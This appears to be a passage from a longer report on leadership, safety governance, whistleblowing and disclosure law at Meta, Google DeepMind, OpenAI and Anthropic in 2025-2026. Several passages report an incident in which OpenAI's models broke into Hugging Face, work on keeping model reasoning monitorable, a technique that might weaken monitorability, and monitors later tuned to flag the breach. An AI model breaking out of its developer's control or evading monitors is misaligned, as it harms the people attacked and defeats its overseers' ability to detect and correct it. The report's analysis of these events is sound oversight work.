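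The evidence that Zuckerberg changed course first is stronger. He contacted Wang because he was already dissatisfied and looking for someone to recruit a new team. Soon after the reorganisation, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* that he was "personally leading" the effort. They thought the real shock had come when the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Meta in open-weight models, which had nothing to do with Wang. Wang had also impressed Zuckerberg for years, so Zuckerberg could choose someone whose views he knew.

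Zuckerberg would probably still have hired an outsider, spent heavily on language models and stopped relying on the Llama 4 team if Wang had turned him down. But another executive might have built a larger organisation or failed to attract the same researchers, and Meta might have been slower to build a personal agent without Friedman's early enthusiasm. Wang and his colleagues seem to have had much more influence on how Meta pursued the strategy than on its decision to adopt it.

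Wang's influence depends on Zuckerberg's continued confidence. The leaders of GenAI also controlled Meta's most important models until one of those models disappointed Zuckerberg. Wang has a formal power they may have lacked, because the framework lets him refuse to release a model. But Zuckerberg could replace him with someone who would approve the release.

The two men have sounded different about the risks in public. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complained that many AI developers' public statements were "so filled with doom". *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Wang called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems. No public record shows that this difference has affected a release. If Wang withheld a model that Zuckerberg wanted to sell, that would be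 much better evidence of Wang's power than anything Meta has disclosed.

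## Google DeepMind: the heads of a laboratory inside a larger company

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Like Meta's laboratory, it belongs to a listed company, Google's parent Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was the laboratory's chief executive until August 2026, but he reported to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Pichai could overrule or replace him, so Hassabis had less formal authority than Altman or Dario Amodei.

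DeepMind's founders tried for years to limit Google's control over their work, but failed. After the 2023 merger with Google's other main AI team, Hassabis had much more say in Google's products, but his laboratory was less independent. In 2026 he handed over the laboratory's daily management.

### The bid for independence

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for $400 million, according to Sifted. For years Google provided money and computers and let DeepMind do long-term research largely on its own.

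TIME reported that when the founders sold DeepMind to Google, they obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern its use, but the board met only once.

The founders then negotiated for a separate legal structure. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists two of their proposals, which a Wall Street Journal report revealed. One was a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a partly separate company, and the other was a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

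Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021. The founders had wanted a check on Google, but Singh reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

The Journal's account of the talks, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, relied on unnamed people. But Hassabis later discussed the failure himself, so the outcome is in little doubt. Google had no obvious reason to agree. It owned DeepMind and paid for its large losses, and a nonprofit structure would probably have cost it much of the return on that spending. The founders had power mainly because they were hard to replace. Anthropic's founders had begun leaving OpenAI only a few months earlier, but Hassabis and Legg stayed at DeepMind.

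Hassabis eventually decided that governance structures were the wrong way to make AI safe. He thought independent boards pursued their own agendas and safety charters set the wrong limits, and that it was better to earn trust inside Google and take part in its decisions. He reached this conclusion after losing the negotiations, so he may have been making the best of a defeat. Still, the OpenAI board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023 gives his view some support.

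### What the merger gave Hassabis

In April 2023, with ChatGPT threatening Google's search business, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team Google had built itself. Until then DeepMind had been a separate company inside Alphabet, as Patel explained in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory. Google said his task was to develop its most capable general AI systems for its next products. In a message that Google DeepMind published, he told staff that the merger would help them build such systems "safely and responsibly".

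Hassabis gained Brain's researchers and far more influence over what Google sold, but in return he had to meet Google's deadlines. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* described a laboratory turning from research to products and cited two sources who reported fatigue among the staff. Hassabis said he was learning more about launching products. Before 2023 DeepMind could leave chatbots to other parts of Google, but afterwards Gemini was its main job.

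Hassabis also did not control everyone at the top of the laboratory. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and reported to Pichai. Pichai would have had to settle any disagreement between Dean and Hassabis about research.

Google enlarged the laboratory again in April 2024. Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to work closer to the people building the models. Hassabis's approach seemed to be succeeding at that point, because he was in charge of both the models and many of the people who checked them.

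### Handing over the laboratory

In June 2025 Pichai appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's deputy and Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, to the additional post of Google's chief AI architect. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Kavukcuoglu led the development of AI-powered products in the new post and reported directly to Pichai. This gave him a way to reach Pichai without going through Hassabis.

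Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also put pressure on the laboratory. He and Larry Page have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes between them, so staff have reason to listen to him whatever his management role. At a meeting of hundreds of employees in April 2026, Brin urged the laboratory to move faster, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Anthropic had just previewed a much stronger model. Google then missed target dates in June and July for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro. In one week in June, it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic.

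On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory as a senior vice-president of Google, and Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The table combines these changes with the safety roles that Google DeepMind described in 2025.

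| Person | Position | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Senior vice-president in charge of Google DeepMind, and Google's chief AI architect | Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet, and chief executive of the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs | Advising Pichai on AGI strategy, and advising Kavukcuoglu and other leaders |
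| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist (in 2025) | Leading the AGI Safety Council |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer (in 2025) | Co-chairing the Responsibility and Safety Council |

The title of chair means something different for Hassabis than for Daniela Amodei, who chairs a board that can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The announcement, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), assigns Hassabis to work with Pichai on strategy and to "advise" Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, but gives him no power to overrule them. He can still take disagreements to Pichai, who will presumably listen to him because he is a Nobel laureate and has led the laboratory since 2010.

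The published evidence fits Hassabis wanting to step back, Pichai wanting him to, or both. In a letter quoted by Gruber (2026), Hassabis wrote, "I've decided that now is the right time", and said he wanted to concentrate on the arrival of AGI. He also described Gemini as being in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", which suggests that he had already handed over much of the work. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer said that Google had been gradually moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

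Three anonymous engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and many other leaders would remain in London and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The reporting lines fit the engineers' account better, because the head of the laboratory is now a senior vice-president of Google.

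Dean left on the same day to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, he said that working outside a public company would let the founders make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. DeepMind's founders had wanted something similar from Google, but Dean got it by leaving, and Alphabet invested in his company. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news, but because both men's moves were announced together, nobody can tell which mattered more to investors.

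### Safety councils and the Frontier Safety Framework

In 2025 Google DeepMind had two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which Ibrahim chaired with Helen King, the company's senior director of responsibility, reviewed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, studied the extreme risks of more powerful systems and recommended safeguards. Because company executives led both councils, neither provided the independent oversight the founders had once sought.

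The laboratory's safety framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under the version of February 2025, decisions worked as follows:

1. Staff test a model regularly to see whether it is approaching one of the levels.
2. If it is, they prepare a plan for responding, and a suitable corporate body reviews and approves the plan.
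3. For a model that has reached a level, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
4. The company makes the model generally available only after the appropriate body has judged the safety case adequate.

The framework named the laboratory's two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. In September 2025 the company extended safety-case reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

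Google DeepMind's framework assigns the final decision to councils, while those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta leave it to individual executives. A council makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to approve a dangerous model. But the framework did not specify which council would decide in a given case, so an outsider could not tell whether Legg, Ibrahim or someone at Google's headquarters had the power to refuse approval. It also did not explain how the councils would resist Pichai if he wanted a model released.

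The councils need reliable test results, and in 2026 Google moved many of the people who produce them. In late August it announced that the laboratory's AI responsibility team of about 90 people would join the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Google's *Featured authors* page lists Kent Walker as head of that organisation. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email.

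Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less able to see what the Gemini teams were building. They also feared missing cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that some asked to transfer to research groups instead and that Google refused. It also reported that Google denied the move would harm the team's work.

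OpenAI had done nearly the opposite a month earlier, when it put its safety teams under a research executive. Google's testers avoided answering to the people who build the models, but they gained a different conflict of interest, because lobbyists have reason to want reassuring results to show governments. They also lost the closeness to the models that Pichai had cited as a reason for moving the Responsible AI teams into the laboratory in 2024.

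### The promise about weapons and surveillance

The founders' influence is easiest to trace through the promise they obtained in 2014. TIME described it as covering any military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology. But the founders had sold the company, and no outside body could enforce the promise for them.

In 2018 Google adopted a rule of its own, mainly because a different group of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Pichai responded with the AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles covered all of Google but were narrower than the 2014 promise. Pichai said the company would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

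The merger made the difference between the two rules matter more. Once DeepMind's research went into products that Google Cloud sold to governments, the laboratory could not easily keep its technology away from military customers. In 2021 Google and Amazon had signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. In May 2024 nearly 200 of the laboratory's staff signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate military use of Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology and create a body to prevent such use. Three months later, four people told TIME that Google had done none of this, and one of them said staff had received "no meaningful response from leadership".

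On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions of weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president responsible for technology and society, signed the post explaining the change. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complicated, and that democracies should lead. They therefore wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new principles Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer named any application it would refuse to build.

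That argument supports some military work, such as defending a democracy against cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason for dropping both exclusions completely, since Google could have allowed defensive uses and still refused to build autonomous weapons or tools for mass surveillance. According to Nolan, many engineers were angry and thought Google was going back on its ethical assurances.

Hassabis signed the post, so he is partly responsible for the change, but that does not show he wanted it. He may have come to believe that democracies needed AI for their defence, or he may have accepted a decision Pichai had already made. Nobody has published evidence that he argued against it. If his position gave him the influence he had hoped for, he either did not use it to preserve the promise or tried and failed. His name on the post was still useful to Google because he was among the people who had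 originally asked for the promise.

The change mattered in practice in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Such a broad permission would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 principles. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk and told the armed forces to stop using its products. Keeping the 2018 principles might therefore have cost Google a lot of government business, though Google could probably have afforded the loss better than Anthropic could.

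More than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at the laboratory, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. By then Pichai, rather than Hassabis, had the power to change the decision. In May some of the London staff began a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI company. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. By August the two sides still disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

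## Senior staff who objected in public in 2026

Hundreds of Google employees signed the letters about military work, so the company could not easily punish any one of them. The researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who publicly criticised their employers' approach to safety in 2026 mostly acted alone or in very small groups. They knew a great deal about the models, but none had the authority to stop a release.

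At least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly announced their departures within about a week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter attracted attention, but fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. Sharma may not have been trying to prevent that change.

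### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' break-in at Hugging Face that July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days inside the company. What they learned therefore probably depended a good deal on how helpful their contacts were.

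OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) reports that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say publicly what any of the three had done. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

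The researchers gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers' cases differ more than OpenAI's single announcement suggests.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR in its comments to Fortune. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI accepted that he should talk to METR but objected to the channel he used or to something he shared.

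Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning humans can still read a model's written reasoning and notice when it is planning something harmful. The three said in the letter that he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

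Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and had found that some of the researchers used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for work. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers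 Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

OpenAI may have had good reasons to act. Details of its infrastructure could help an attacker or a competitor, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check what an employee shared. In their carefully worded denials, the researchers wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone beyond their jobs, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. This reads more like an argument that the rules were unclear than a claim that they followed every rule.

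Still, the three made specific statements under their own names, while OpenAI made only general ones. OpenAI could have used its records to rebut any of their statements that were false. It may have withheld details for legal reasons or to protect the information involved, but outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a serious leak or an awkward relationship with an evaluator.

The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind the Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disliked it for a similar reason. In a public exchange with Greenblatt, he wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (The Next Web, 2026). If competitors believed OpenAI had gained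 an advantage by making its models less monitorable, they might do the same. That risk makes the researchers' denial more plausible, though it does not rule out a leak by someone who thought the public needed to know.

### Inquiries and access after the dismissals

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for employees who work with outside safety organisations. They did not threaten to sue.

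They were particularly worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit METR's work. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks, but it named no date and had not yet published the terms. Even evaluators with excellent access depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the dismissals gave employees a reason to be cautious.

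Wang wrote that the dismissals sent colleagues a clear message that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. Such an effect is hard to measure, because an employee who decides not to speak up leaves no record of it. An earlier case may have made the warning more believable. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

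The dismissals led directly to one congressional inquiry. On 29 October Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, asking for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The letter created public pressure, but its signers were in the House minority and could not compel Altman to answer.

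Further official action had causes other than the researchers' letter. In the same week as the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These cases could force OpenAI to hand over documents about its treatment of safety staff.

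The House Democrats also described a less publicised objection, which is better evidence of how much influence staff without formal authority have. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If that is right, the employees raised the problem early with people who could fix it but did not persuade them.

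On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This gives some support to the two employees, although OpenAI's engineers knew by then what kind of attack the monitors had to catch. The earlier warnings may have helped OpenAI decide what to build, but it improved its monitoring only after an embarrassing public incident.

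### Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

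Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. The Center for AI Safety reported in its September newsletter that he considered current models low-risk.

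Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than Coxon's, because he still worked there and was criticising the state of research that he led. The extinction estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but he was well placed to know whether the company had a plan. He kept his job even though Anthropic was weeks away from offering its shares to the public, which suggests it tolerated more open pessimism than many companies would. His case is a poor comparison with the OpenAI dismissals, however, because he expressed an opinion and nobody accused him of mishandling confidential information.

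Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day. Several developments that Coxon might have welcomed soon followed. Altman made his promise about evaluators four days after the resignation, and in the same month Anthropic announced permanent access for outside evaluators and Amodei began calling for slower AI development. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

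Not all of this was due to Coxon. In late August, METR had published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and both companies were already under pressure to give outsiders access. Greater access also does not meet his main objection, because an evaluator can report what it finds but the company still decides what to build. The pause is closer to what he wanted, but it came almost 12 weeks later, when Anthropic had other reasons for it. His resignation probably put more pressure on the companies not to appear complacent that September, and neither has acknowledged any larger effect.

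David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because his job required him to learn what many teams had found and decide how to describe it. But OpenAI's reply contained only general assurances, and nobody has linked a particular change in its reports or procedures to his departure. His main influence probably came from writing the safety reports, and he gave that up when he left.

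Employees of AI companies also made collective appeals, which are less risky for each signer. They addressed one to the US government in July 2026. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". By November, Amodei was using the same language in the title of his essay about Anthropic's pause. Employees may therefore have given executives a more acceptable way to talk about slowing down. Amodei's use of their language does not show that he decided to pause because of them, especially as he ran a competing company.

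### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October, the three dismissed researchers published their letter and asked their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". But that same day, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit.

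Much of this disagreement depends on who would replace the people who leave. Suppose a safety researcher prevents ten serious mistakes a year, and the person her company would hire in her place would prevent eight. By staying, she prevents two extra mistakes a year. The same subtraction applies to any harm she does. If her work also helps the company release powerful models sooner, but her replacement would help almost as much, her departure would barely slow the company.

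People who argue for staying usually assume that anyone who left would be replaced by someone much less careful, or not replaced. They also point out that staff inside a company see dangers first. Korbak and colleagues described safety researchers as a "frontline defense", and Korbak's work with METR shows how an insider can help outsiders do their jobs. If a company lost everyone like Hubinger, it would still train models, but fewer of its staff would be willing to admit in public that it lacked a plan.

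The argument for leaving assumes instead that the company cannot easily replace the people it loses. This is more plausible when many leave together. One researcher's successor may be nearly as good, but if a hundred leave, the company will run out of strong candidates, and those it finds may ask why the others went. Bengio appealed to a whole group, so estimates of what one departure would achieve understate the effect of what he asked for. Safety staff may also give their employer credibility with customers and politicians, which it would lose if they left.

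If an irreplaceable employee leaves, the company slows down, but its models also become less safe while it looks for a replacement. How she should weigh these effects depends on her job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure removed little direct safety work. For a researcher who spends all her time testing safeguards, the case for leaving relies much more on protest and lost credibility.

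OpenAI's record gives some support to each side. It replaced its heads of safety systems but closed the Superalignment team after Leike resigned in 2024. A departure may therefore have little effect on the company, or it may help to end the work that the person led. In the staff's most successful threat to leave, in November 2023, more than 700 people made a single demand that the board could meet within days. A demand to build AI more safely is harder to enforce, because the employees would have to agree on what counts as meeting it.

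Staying can also change people. An employee who accepts one disappointing decision to keep her influence may find the next one easier to accept. She can partly guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign. She also has fewer chances to object than she might expect, because a colleague who refuses too often may be dismissed. Leaving, however, is hard to reverse, and much of what a former employee knows will soon be out of date.

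Senior staff can also take a middle course and join an evaluator or a government institute, which need people who know how AI companies work. These organisations can publish criticism that would be difficult for an employee to publish, but they still depend on the companies for access.

### What the law protects

The three researchers may have little legal protection for sharing information with evaluators. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, said that California law protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private groups or the press. In remarks that Nolan quoted, he said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

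California has a general whistleblower law for all employees and a newer one for employees of frontier AI companies. The newer law is part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which also requires these companies to publish safety information. The table compares both laws with a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
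| California's general law | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of state or federal law | Public authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for AI developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
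| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior |

SB 53 mainly helps people who see a serious danger in conduct that may not be illegal, but its standard is high. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to prove it.

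A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. If Balesni raised a sufficiently serious danger with executives or his managers, this rule could require OpenAI to justify his dismissal in much more detail than it has in public. Messages to Greenblatt or METR would not count as protected reports, and OpenAI could cite them as its independent reason for dismissing him.

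Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors. A junior researcher can therefore reach the board without relying on her manager.

SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might have something to report. It excludes contractors, and it probably would not have covered a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, because assessing safety incidents was not his job. General whistleblower law would still have protected him, but only if he suspected that Anthropic was breaking the law. Hubinger's job may well qualify under SB 53, but a post on X is not a protected report, so his position depended largely on whether Anthropic would tolerate what he wrote.

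Confidentiality agreements create another difficulty. In 2024 the press obtained restrictive agreements that OpenAI used with its staff, and whistleblowers filed a complaint alleging that its severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal, according to *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but companies can still use confidentiality terms to stop them from giving the same information to a journalist or an evaluator.

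There are good reasons for that limit. Anyone can call an organisation an AI safety group, and a law that protected every disclosure to such a group could let employees pass valuable secrets to people with no duty to guard them. But METR was working at OpenAI's invitation. A narrower law could protect good-faith communication with evaluators the company has engaged, provided they keep technical secrets confidential. Korbak would then have known which conversations he could not be fired for, and OpenAI could still have punished leaks to anyone else.

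The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would extend protection to contractors and to employees outside California, and would prevent companies from using employment contracts to waive those rights. But it protects reports to federal authorities, Congress and superiors, so an employee in Korbak's position would still have no clear protection for what he told METR. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

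## What the law requires companies to disclose about senior roles

Securities law and the new AI laws determine what companies must disclose. Delaware company law sets their officers' duties, and whistleblower laws protect employees who reveal certain dangers. In early December 2026, none of these laws required a frontier AI company to publicly name its head of safety simply because that person held the job. A company that sells shares to the public may have to name the person for another reason, such as their influence over company policy.

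### Which people a listed company must name

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to identify their executive officers. The definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *Definition of “executive officer”* (2025), covers the president, any vice-president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a title alone does not determine who qualifies, so a company has to examine what each person does.

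There is a strong case that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive officer, because he helps decide which models to release and proposes changes to the safety policy. The case is weaker for a head of safety who runs tests and advises someone else. The company makes the first judgement about who qualifies, and it has some reason to keep the list short because executive officers must report their trades in its shares and may have to disclose their pay.

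Four rules cover most of what a company must publish about senior people. The first is Item 401, *Directors, executive officers, promoters and control persons*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Rule | People covered | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Item 401 | Directors and executive officers | Names, ages, positions, terms of office, recent careers, family ties, and any arrangement under which someone got the job |
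| Item 402 | Directors and the "named executive officers", usually five people | Pay, and for the officers an explanation of what it is meant to reward |
| Item 403 | Directors, executive officers and holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares | How many shares they own |
| Item 404 | The same people and their close relatives | Dealings with the company worth more than $120,000 in which they have a material interest |

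Item 401 also covers what the law firm Olshan (2017) calls "significant employees", who are not executive officers but whose contribution may be important enough for the company to identify them. The rule gives research scientists as an example. This requirement does not apply to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Anthropic therefore had to consider which researchers to name when it went public, but Alphabet and Meta do not have to, and Anthropic will not have to in later years.

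The pay rules cover fewer people. Cooley's *Are You an Officer?* (2025) distinguishes executive officers from named executive officers, whose individual pay appears in the filing. At a large company, the named officers are normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. Smaller companies and "emerging growth companies" can report pay for just the chief executive and two others. Anthropic did not check the emerging-growth box on the cover of its S-1, so it had to follow the full rules.

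The explanation of pay could show whether a president's bonus depends on revenue, model releases or safety goals, although a company may withhold exact targets if publishing them would help competitors. A researcher who earns more than the chief executive appears in the pay tables only if she is an executive officer.

A listed company must also announce within four business days that its president, operating chief or another named executive officer is leaving. It has no such duty for a head of safety outside that group. Even if OpenAI had been listed in July 2026, it could probably have let the public learn of Johannes Heidecke's departure from the press.

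### Proposals to disclose less about pay

On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed narrowing its pay disclosure rules to concentrate on the chief executive and the chief financial officer (*Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, 2026). Investors would then probably learn much less about the pay of presidents, chief scientists and chief technology officers. The proposal would also amend the rules on share ownership and related-party dealings.

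The SEC's proposed changes are not yet in force. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 shareholder documents under the existing rules. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, most companies could first use them in 2028 and would have to follow them in 2029.

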